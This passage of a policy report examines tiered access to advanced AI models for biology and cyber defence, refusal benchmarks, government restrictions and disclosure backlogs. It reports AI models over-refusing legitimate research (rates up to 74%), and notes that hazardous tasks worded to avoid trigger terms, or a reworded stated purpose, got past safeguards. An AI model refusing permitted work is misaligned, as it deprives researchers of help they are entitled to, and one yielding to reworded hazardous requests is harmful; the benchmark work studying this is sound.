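The fifth route, Rosalind Biodefense, covers the cost of access. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched the program in May 2026 with one track for outside developers and another for selected US government and allied partners. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, for example, planned to add GPT-Rosalind to a system that screens mutant enzymes for use in medicines and other countermeasures.

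Applicants to the developer programme have to explain their project, budget, security and plans for sharing the results. The form in OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* has 13 boxes of up to 2,500 characters each. OpenAI accepts revised proposals but does not give detailed feedback on rejected ones.

### One lab, from application to first use

A virology lab at a US university that wants GPT-6 Rosalind Research must first learn which route to use, which is itself a barrier. If the university has an Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, the lab must ask the university's administrator or OpenAI's account team. If not, the principal investigator (the scientist who heads the lab) or a designated lead applies for the Academic Plan. Another department's approval does not extend to the lab just because both use university email addresses.

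If the university has an Enterprise agreement, someone with authority to represent it signs in, verifies the organisation, describes the research and its intended use, and submits the application. OpenAI's instructions give no target time for a decision. After the application passes the reviews, a verified owner or administrator of the university's OpenAI organisation must accept the terms, acknowledge the price and authorise activation before the lab can use the model.

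Activation still does not give the scientists access. OpenAI describes the remaining set-up for Enterprise customers:

1. An administrator invites the scientists to the approved workspace, and the owner puts them in a group.
2. The owner creates a custom role, turns on the life science and other required permissions, and assigns the role to the group. An administrator without owner status cannot do this.
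3. The owner keeps the model off for ordinary members and checks everyone's other roles, because one role can grant what another withholds.
4. GPT-6 Rosalind Research begins with a two-week preview for administrators, during which it stays off unless an administrator enables it.

A postdoc in the lab who now opens ChatGPT's Chat tab still won't find the model, because it is available only in two other tools, Work and Codex. In Codex she also has to install a life science plugin, which does not itself grant access to the model. None of these steps is difficult, but someone with legal authority has to apply and a workspace owner has to handle the set-up. The virologist doing the research has the most to gain but controls the fewest steps, so complying mostly means waiting for colleagues.

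A lab on the Academic Plan does not need the custom roles because its lead manages access directly, and its seats are free. But OpenAI's enterprise privacy arrangements do not automatically apply to the plan, so a lab that works with patient data would need to settle privacy arrangements with its university first.

### Anthropic's route

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest Mythos is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use but has stronger safeguards. A biomedical organisation that passes the check therefore mainly gains fewer restrictions rather than a more capable model.

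By default, Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days. Customers of the cyber programme who already have zero data retention can keep it for now, but Anthropic mentions no exception for life scientists. A drug company that wants to keep its unpublished compounds secret may have to wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the planned system that would store the records on the customer's side.

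How much a scientist gains from verification depends on the work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks for AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes this small difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. Anthropic also published a Mythos score of 85.1% for designing new protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target), but no score for Fable.

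Scientists on the default tier had a harder time with the earlier Fable 5, because Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at launch. This let the company release the model for other uses while it refined its classifier. Blocked requests went to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, which was less disruptive than an outright refusal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Health and educational questions benefited most. Anthropic continued to divert requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

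### What refusals cost on the default tier

Two benchmarks measure how often models refuse biology requests that they should accept, and they seem to disagree. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built one of them, BioTIER, from 542 prompts that 15 experts wrote by hand and approved by consensus over three rounds. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* sorts the prompts into three classes.

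| Class | Prompts | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Refuse everyone |
| Biomedical Dual Use Research of Concern | 149 | Refuse the general public, but answer verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Answer everyone |

SecureBio tried the prompts on 52 models from ten developers. On the first two classes together, the least cautious model refused fewer than 10% of prompts and the most cautious refused nearly all of them. The most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half. On Related Biology, many models answered every prompt, and all of them answered at least 75%. Most of the wrongly refused prompts were close to dangerous topics, so SecureBio suspects misjudged borderline cases more than blanket refusals.

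A model can also become safer without refusing more harmless requests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became almost 30% more likely to refuse the dangerous prompts over three months, after Google added a filter outside the model. It still answered the harmless ones as often as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer dangerous prompts over the same period, so any single set of scores soon goes out of date.

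These results make the default tier seem to hinder biologists very little, but BioTIER counts a refusal in the middle class as correct, and that class contains questions that some vaccine researchers need to ask. For an unverified virologist, such a refusal is a loss, even though the model has done what SecureBio recommends. The Related Biology score measures the safeguards' mistakes but omits the legitimate work they block on purpose, which tiered access is supposed to restore.

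The second benchmark more closely resembles scientists' everyday work. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, built BioSecBench-Refusal with 14 experts. It has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 "red-team" tasks, which look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports results for 16 combinations of an AI model and the software that runs it as an agent. They refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks. Nearly all refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the red-team tasks.

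Part of that reversal comes from the design of the tasks. The routine tasks contained many words that could trigger a filter, such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the experts wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious ones. The comparison therefore shows that a careful attacker can get past these safeguards more easily than a scientist who describes her work plainly, but not that the models would accept openly dangerous requests more readily than safe ones. The refusal rates for the two kinds of task rose and fell together across the combinations, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect). LatchBio takes this as a sign that both rates depend on how a request is worded.

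The routine tasks may also be less harmless than the name suggests. They are legitimate when done by the scientists who published them, but SecureBio might put some of them in its middle class, to be answered only for verified researchers. This would explain some of the gap between the two benchmarks. The format would also explain some of it, since LatchBio asked agents to carry out analyses full of technical terms.

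The source of the refusals is the most useful result for designing access tiers. With GPT-5.5, a filter outside the model blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model refused another 4%. In the cyber test described earlier, removing the outer filters barely helped because the model kept refusing. In biology, a tier that only relaxed the filters might restore much more. The model would probably refuse more than 4% in that case, however, because the tasks the filter blocked never reached the model, and it might refuse some of them.

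LatchBio also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable, and suggests that such reasoning could help models recognise threats. The gain was small, with GPT-5.5 and Grok catching 14.5–19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% when they carried out the work. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of routine tasks. On these figures, more reflection hindered honest users at least as much as attackers.

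### Three designs on paper

Carter and Butchello (2026) propose stricter user checks for more dangerous tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security think tank. They also propose lighter checks for people who use a tool through an API than for people who download it, because the developer can monitor API use and keep the tool's safeguards in place.

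| Risk level | Example of a tool | Checks to download it | Checks to use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | None | None |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or genome sequences, untested in the laboratory | Affiliation | None |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene therapy virus that evade immunity | Affiliation, identity and scientific standing | Affiliation |
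| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | All of these, plus a specific project | Affiliation, identity and scientific standing |

Users can show affiliation with an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group, or a reasonable explanation. The developer might confirm identity by holding a video call or checking a government ID. Publications or conference talks can show scientific standing, and grant documents or a colleague who knows the plans can confirm a project. Companies that make synthetic DNA often demand more for high-risk orders, including a signature from a biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello consider a lighter check reasonable for AI tools, which supply designs rather than physical material.

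These checks cover the user and the project, while OpenAI also has requirements for the organisation's internal security and finances. A small lab with a well-known head and a funded project could pass NTI's highest level and still fail OpenAI's criteria because nobody there monitors insider threats.

*Know Your Scientist* relies mainly on institutions to verify users. Unlike NTI's levels, its three tiers are layers of protection that apply to every user. In the first, a scientist applies through her institution, which confirms her identity, role and purpose and vouches for her. The company that hosts the model decides which institutions it trusts, and requires more of them for riskier models. The company also rejects any person or organisation on a government sanctions list.

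In the second layer, software screens the model's outputs and sends suspicious ones to a human reviewer. The reviewer would let a user who has declared that she develops influenza vaccines generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, but would look more closely if the user had claimed to study mitochondrial genomes. The third layer is for detecting such mismatches between declared work and outputs over time, and a person has to review the case before the company suspends anyone.

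Feldman and colleagues expect little friction, because scientists already seek institutional approval for experiments and grants and would need only one more approval. They don't measure this, and the delays Lavinda found suggest that one more request can be slow. They also want companies to share lists of expelled users. This would stop an impostor from moving to another provider, but a scientist expelled by mistake would lose access everywhere.

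The third proposal restricts data instead of models. In *Science* in February 2026, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, summarises the plan. Each level adds controls to those below it, according to how much the data could help someone build a model with dangerous abilities. The strictest controls would apply to a narrow range of new virology data, especially data that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people or how it evades immunity.

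The case for controlling sensitive data rests on evidence that two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left viral data out of training. Most biologists would never encounter these controls, which would apply to people who train models. In an outbreak, however, scientists need to share this kind of data quickly, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge the conflict.

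NTI's plan also depends on adoption by academic labs, which develop many of the newest biological models. The Virginia academic, who sits on promotion committees, doubts that the labs will adopt it, because universities reward scientists for releasing code and models openly, and maintaining a managed service for years costs money.

### Who falls outside

Independent scientists have the fewest options. Trusted Access for Biology Research requires an organisational affiliation, and GPT-Rosalind is available to organisations and university labs. Rosalind Biodefense is open to "other qualified research teams", but applicants must answer questions about their team's security and organisational readiness, which someone working alone would struggle to demonstrate.

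Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an outsider, vet the project and take responsibility for it. They add that a refusal to sponsor someone would be a sign of risk. This seems doubtful, because a university gains little from sponsoring a stranger and could lose its own access if the stranger misbehaved, so it would have reason to refuse even people it considered harmless. NTI's framework is easier for outsiders to satisfy at its middle levels, where a reasonable explanation can replace the usual credentials. Even so, some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. For this reason, one interviewee wanted a human to assess applicants.

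No rule excludes firms for being small, and Rosalind Biodefense explicitly invites small firms, but the controls are hard for them to meet. A biotech company with five employees would struggle to separate duties among its staff or to appoint an insider-threat monitor who is independent of the people being monitored. OpenAI also limits ordinary GPT-Rosalind access to internal research, so a start-up cannot build the model into a product for its customers. Biodefense projects can serve outsiders, but OpenAI favours those that share their results widely, which may not suit a firm that depends on its intellectual property for income.

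The clearest barrier for universities outside the United States is that the Academic Plan accepts only labs at US universities. GPT-Rosalind as a whole was limited to the US when it launched in April, according to AI Directory's *OpenAI announces GPT-Rosalind biology-focused AI model*. OpenAI's current rules for Enterprise and Business customers state no such limit, so a foreign university could apply through one of those agreements, but it would not get the Academic Plan's free seats. It could also propose a biodefense project, since Bind (2026), a software company, describes the biodefense programme as open worldwide.

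The restriction applies only to the biology model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* accepts faculty and postdocs at eligible institutions in any supported country if they have published relevant research in the past three years. Postdocs can apply for that programme themselves, but it does not include GPT-Rosalind. In the US, postdocs whose university has no Enterprise agreement need the head of their lab, or a designated lead, to apply for the Academic Plan.

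## Whom have the AI schemes reached, and whom have they missed?

Project Glasswing has the clearest head count of any scheme, but accounts of it differ. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* put it at about 40 organisations in April 2026. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside launch partners, including Google, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Axios' figure leaves out the launch partners, and the two groups together make up the "roughly 50" that Anthropic has cited since.

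| Date in 2026 | Company | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Roughly 50 | Organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview |
| April | OpenAI | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | A plan for expanding Trusted Access for Cyber |
| June 2 | Anthropic | About 150 more | Organisations chosen for Glasswing |
| June 26 | OpenAI | About 20 | Customers the US government approved for GPT-5.6 Sol |

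OpenAI's April figure is the number of people it intended to give access to. They still had to pass the checks, which the company expected to take time. Anthropic's June figure is also higher than actual use, because each new organisation had to meet security requirements before it got the model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* counted more than 200 companies and governments in the two groups combined.

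Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing had reached about 0.1% of them. This share doesn't measure uptake, because Anthropic picked the partners and most of the others had no chance to join. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people, which is true of few water companies or small software projects. The tiers that opened in October admit a much wider range of applicants.

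The announcements name only the organisations that were admitted or that the company hoped to admit. They omit how many applied, were approved, gave up partway or used the access afterwards, though there are a few clues. Anthropic said that every early Glasswing member began using Mythos at large scale within weeks, so hardly anyone dropped out between approval and use. But Anthropic had hand-picked these partners and set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the project, and an ordinary applicant gets neither advantage.

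There are also signs of strong demand for access. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos, and Anthropic attributes its late Red Team Access reviews to high demand. This evidence doesn't show how many eligible defenders never sought access.

### The government restrictions of June 2026

The US government could still block access for partners the company had approved. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework, which the order described as voluntary, for the government to examine the most advanced AI systems for up to 30 days before release. A week after the Glasswing expansion, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to its existing partners. Within days, a Trump directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic took both offline, as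 AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports.

The directive was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost the models too. Anthropic probably had no quick way to separate the two groups. A check on an organisation does not record the citizenship of everyone who works there, and the public model had no such check. The Glasswing members chosen in June came from more than 15 countries, so some were based abroad.

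On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 customers. It called the arrangement temporary and said it should not become "the long-term default".

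The government's main reason was the hacking ability that Anthropic had described. Officials had worried since the spring that criminals could use a model like Mythos to find software flaws and attack critical networks. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and in effect announced a cyber weapon. Sacks thought the announcement had alarmed people but that there was "some truth to it". OpenAI said Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold, but conceded that the model might create unforeseen risks in combination with other tools.

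These are reasons for caution with a strong hacking model, but not for using citizenship to separate safe users from dangerous ones. A foreign engineer at an approved company could meet every other requirement and still have no document they could submit to gain access.

Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, objected that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action against Fable. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* also quotes him as calling the action "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" for a government that wants to beat China.

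If Stamos is right about the comparison, the ban took a tool away from defenders without hindering attackers, who could switch to another model. The objection is strongest for Fable, which already blocked risky cyber requests. It is weaker for Mythos, which had fewer blocks, yet Mythos came back first. The government could defend restoring Mythos first on the grounds that a small vetted group is easier to watch than the general public. Stamos has a stake in the matter as chief product officer of Corridor, an AI security company, though testing could settle the claim about other models.

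Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected instead to the procedure, complaining that appointees were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, without any law or oversight. Someone left off the government's list in June had no published criteria to meet, while an applicant who fails one of Anthropic's checks at least gets a decision and can try again after a week.

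### Two companies as gatekeepers

Axios describes a similar unease about the companies. Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models, which two AI companies grant. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's launch partners, so they could work with a model that some of their rivals could not buy. Both AI companies earn money from the arrangement and are considering going public.

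OpenAI made much the same complaint when it expanded its own scheme in April. Fouad Matin, one of its cyber researchers, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Yet OpenAI limited its most permissive model to vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted, and did not at first offer it to US government agencies. A company that controls access has to make some of these choices, even if it means to be generous.

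Nobody has yet shown that firms with early access pulled ahead. Axios said to watch for discoveries or products that outsiders could not match. Any advantage would be smaller if public models could do most of the same work. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May progress report, said that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

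Since August, Anthropic has tried to extend the benefits of Mythos to more users without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can prompt the model directly and steer it towards an attack. A product that runs Mythos in the background and returns only a security alert or a suggested patch is much harder to misuse. Any customer on an Enterprise plan can now use Mythos to scan their own code through a product called Claude Security, once an administrator turns it on. Anthropic is also helping security vendors build Mythos into tools that hospitals and utilities already use.

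Customers who get the model through a vendor's product don't have to apply for anything, which removes most of the steps at which people drop out. Rival vendors are worse off, because Anthropic still chooses whose products contain the model. The launch announcement suggested that an independent body, drawing on companies and governments, might eventually be best placed to run such large security projects. That would address part of the complaint if the body also decided who got access.

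### Defenders without special access

Defenders who have no trusted tier work with the default models, and *Defensive Refusal Bias*, published in March 2026, comes closest to measuring how much this hinders them. The overall refusal rate, reported earlier, was 12.2%, but rates varied widely by model. Campbell and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the students' requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6%.

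The models also refused more often when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", at 30.5% compared with 11.2% for other requests. They refused 50% of requests that combined such a word with a statement of authorisation, compared with 28.7% of those with attack words alone. The published rates imply that only about ten requests had both features, so the 50% figure could easily be due to chance. The larger comparisons described earlier are stronger evidence that authorisation didn't help.

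In one case, a student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, to train "cyber athletes" for a competition. Llama refused, but it helped when the researchers changed the stated purpose to improving the team's skills at a "cybersecurity challenge", though neither request included any proof of who was asking.

Campbell and colleagues also tested what best predicts a refusal. A program that used only the presence of attack words or an authorisation statement did little better than guessing (0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). One that used a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.827. The models therefore seem to react to how closely a request's meaning resembles an attack, and malware analysis will still resemble one even if the analyst avoids a few alarming words.

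The true refusal rates are probably lower than the published ones. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with software that searched for phrases such as "I can't help". When three of them labelled 200 answers by hand, they classed 35% as refusals, while the software had classed 50% of the same answers that way. The 12.2% figure cannot be corrected simply, because refusals were far more common in those 200 answers than in the full collection. The researchers call their figures upper bounds and think the patterns still hold.

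A person whose request is refused can reword it or do the job by hand, but an automated agent in the middle of an incident may be unable to do either. The agent's instructions are also likely to include the kind of authorisation statement that made refusals more common. This concern is untested, because the study did not include agents.

Models newer than these three still turn away some legitimate security work, at least at release. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios in June that the company had been deliberately conservative with Fable 5 and that it might divert some legitimate requests to a weaker model, but she did not say how often.

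### What the chosen partners found

The partners admitted to Glasswing reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in its first month, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

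CNA reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. By October, more than 33,000 of the flaws had so far been rated high or critical.

The figure of 129,000 flaws comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, so Anthropic calls it an undercount and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, or some 645,000 flaws. That extrapolation is shaky because partners with a lot to report may have been more willing to answer the survey, in which case the others would have found far fewer flaws each. The 129,000 is a reasonable minimum, as long as the partners checked their findings properly.

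These numbers don't show how many flaws the partners would have found with a public model and the same effort. The Firefox comparison comes closest, but it involves different versions of the browser and possibly more staff time. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, rejects the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and that hardly any of the flaws had a patch.

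Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The industry usually waits 90 days. Anthropic has since published a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that it did not alter the record. Schneier's point about patches is harder to answer.

### More flaws than people to fix them

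Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happens to the flaws its models find in open-source software. The count covers the company's own scanning, not the partners' 129,000. On November 2 it stood as follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
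| Reported to maintainers without review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Both reviewing and patching are limited by how much work people can do. Reviewers at six firms had checked only about one in six candidate flaws. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. In May, some had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and maintainers were also dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people.

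The 12% figure makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is, because some of the reports were recent and a maintainer may fix a flaw quietly without Anthropic noticing. Companies that repair their own code move faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, its customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Organisations with paid engineers seem to get much more out of these tools than volunteers do, whichever model finds the flaws.

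Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 fixes, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). He counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 comes from Anthropic's dashboard. It is unclear why the two differ. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2.

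Garrity also counts duplicates, meaning flaws that somebody else had already reported. These rose from 2 to 1,670 in the same two months. Garrity blames the delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first. Duplicates waste Anthropic's effort, but the software may be just as safe if the other person's report led to a repair.

A third criticism, from Garrity, is that the danger seems to have been exaggerated, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence either way, since the purpose of finding a flaw early is to repair it before anyone can exploit it.

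### Free scans for open-source projects

In October Anthropic responded to the shortage of reviewers with OSS Scanner, which runs free security scans of open-source projects and emails the results to maintainers without human review. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports that some maintainers had asked for unreviewed reports, and that Anthropic had already sent about 5,000 of them to people who wanted them.

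Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a trial of an early version. Professional testers examined 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects and judged 85 fit for formal disclosure, 11 real but already known, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains widely used encryption software, found Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better. Reports with a working exploit are especially useful because an engineer can confirm them at once.

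The maintainers of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, had a worse experience. According to VulnCheck, they rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine. The trial and the curl results may both be accurate. The trial covered only findings rated high or critical, and the testers applied Anthropic's disclosure criteria. Maintainers judge a report by what their project promises to protect against, which Anthropic warns the scanner can misunderstand.

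Applications for the scanner are one of the few sign-up figures for any of these schemes. Infobae, citing The Hacker News, reports 116 applications by the time of the announcement, and Root.cz's *Anthropic má bezplatný test zranitelností pro open source software* reports about 240 soon afterwards. Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects by early November, but the comparison is rough because it still had to assess the 240 applications one by one, and some of the 680 projects may not qualify.

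Applying takes some work, because a maintainer has to submit a configuration file describing the project and a sealed test environment with no internet connection. Eligibility favours established projects that matter to infrastructure or users' security. Anthropic also intends the service for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time for more. This is sensible, since unreviewed reports would only add to the backlog of a team that is already behind, but it means that the most overstretched maintainers, who were the original concern, are advised not to apply.

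In August Anthropic set up a separate fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects to patch flaws, automate that work, or rebuild software so that whole classes of attack no longer succeed. The fund began with a few large grants. However, the credits pay for use of Claude, so they cannot fund more working hours for volunteers who have no spare time.

### Utilities, hospitals and local governments

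The shortage of people is worst in small public services. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and more than 90% of them serve fewer than 10,000 people (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). Many of these 45,000 or more small utilities have nobody whose main job is security. In its June expansion, Glasswing added organisations from power, water and healthcare, but it was looking for those whose failure would affect very large numbers of people.

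The AI companies have set up separate programmes for smaller bodies, and these mostly provide credits, training or help through a supplier. Anthropic's scheme for state, local, tribal and territorial governments offers a total of up to $15 million in credits. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each and that participants join groups with weekly training from Anthropic's engineers. If every grant were for the full $100,000, the scheme would cover 150 governments. Smaller grants would reach more, but still only a small part of the country's towns, counties and districts.

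The credits cover Anthropic's public models but not Mythos. This probably matters little to many local governments, as with the small water company described earlier. Anthropic says that one state's security team found more than 40 flaws within hours. But the first named participants, California and Texas, are hardly typical of governments that lack security staff, since Texas has its own Cyber Command.

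OpenAI's $1 billion commitment is much larger. It includes training, technical support and partnerships as well as subsidised use of the company's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). One part is a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a network through which state and local governments exchange warnings about attacks. The Center for Internet Security (2026), which runs the network, plans to include organisations of different sizes and levels of skill and to publish guidance from what they learn. Its announcement doesn't state how many will take part.

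Axios reports that many of these bodies also need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect. A model can list the weaknesses in a pumping station's controls, but a person has to decide whether a repair might stop the pumps. Mynavi News' *日立、Anthropicの重要インフラ向けサイバー防衛プログラムに参画* (2026) reports that infrastructure operators often leave known flaws in place because they cannot shut a system down to install a patch.

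This is one reason Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which began in October, works through suppliers that operators already trust. The suppliers build Claude into products and services for power, water, manufacturing and transport, so operators don't have to apply for a tier or learn to use a model. Hitachi, a founding partner, will share its knowledge of industrial control systems with the programme. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with more than 35 technology and security firms. An operator that has no such supplier, or can't afford one, gets little from either arrangement.

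Two other projects try to close that gap by providing the supplier's work for free. DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer security experts that works with a water industry association, announced in August that it would pay security firms to monitor small utilities at no charge to the utilities. It is looking for charitable grants to fund this, and its founder thinks the federal government will ultimately have to step in. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) describes Project Watershed 250, in which 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and the industrial security firm Dragos, offer free security and AI tools to Texas water utilities for six months. It is unclear what the utilities will do when the six months end, particularly about tools that need someone to watch them.

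Announcements of this kind give the money on offer or the companies helping, but seldom the number of utilities or towns that have joined. The broadest public figure is Anthropic's estimate, reported in Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, that about 500 federal, state and local government organisations use Claude. That figure covers every kind of use, from writing software to answering letters, so it would include a town whose clerk drafts minutes with Claude but whose computers nobody has ever checked for flaws.

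## When does a hurdle screen out the wrong people?

AI companies do not publish how many people look at an application and give up, or who they are. Economists who have studied the same problem in welfare and public health disagree about whom a hurdle keeps out. Some argue that people who barely want a benefit will not work for it, so those who make the effort are the ones who need it. Others argue that the effort is hardest for the people the programme most wants to reach.

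### The case for ordeals

Nichols and Zeckhauser gave the classic defence of hurdles in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). A government wants to help people in need, but it cannot observe need directly, and some claimants are impostors. It can impose an ordeal, a burden that people must bear to qualify and that benefits nobody else. Eyal and Herlitz count long waits, travel and form-filling as examples in healthcare. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a payment and another would gain 10. If the ordeal reduces each person's wellbeing by 11 units, the first would still gain 89 units overall and applies, while the second would lose one unit and does not.

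In that example, anyone who applies gets the payment. When approval is uncertain, a person applies if

p × b > c

where p is the chance of approval they expect, b is the benefit to them, and c is the total cost of applying, including the learning, compliance and psychological costs described earlier.

A hurdle that is equally hard for everyone can sort people well if the intended recipients have much more to gain. It works better if it is easiest for them. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of an insurer that pays for treatment only in hospital. Most seriously ill patients would want to be there anyway, so the rule burdens them little, but it deters people with minor complaints. The sorting reverses if the burden falls mainly on the intended recipients. Suppose one of them would gain 100 units but is too ill to queue and would lose 120 units by trying. She stays away, while a healthy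 person who would gain 10 units and lose 5 by queuing applies.

It can be hard to tell whom a hurdle burdens more. An hour in a queue costs a well-paid person more money, but Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* that it may reduce a poor person's welfare more. Similarly, an afternoon of forms costs a bank more in wages than it costs a volunteer programmer, but the bank will hardly notice.

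### The behavioural reply

The rule assumes that people estimate p, b and c correctly and then act on the result. Behavioural economists doubt that people in difficulty can always do this. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) summarises these economists' argument that poverty imposes a "bandwidth tax", because constant worry about money uses up the attention that a form requires. The tendency to put off effort can add to the problem. If the neediest people are the most distracted, a hurdle drives away those with the most to gain.

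Finkelstein and Notowidigdo model such errors by writing the perceived benefit as (1 + ε) × b, where b is the actual benefit. ε is zero for someone who judges the benefit correctly and negative for someone who underestimates it. Suppose a benefit is worth $1,000, approval is certain and applying costs $600. A person with an ε of −0.5 sees a benefit of only $500 and doesn't apply, although applying would leave her $400 better off.

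Errors like this change how much harm a hurdle does. A slightly longer form drives away people who thought access was barely worth the effort. They lose almost nothing if they judged the benefit correctly but may lose a great deal if they underestimated it, so counting the people who give up is not enough to measure the harm.

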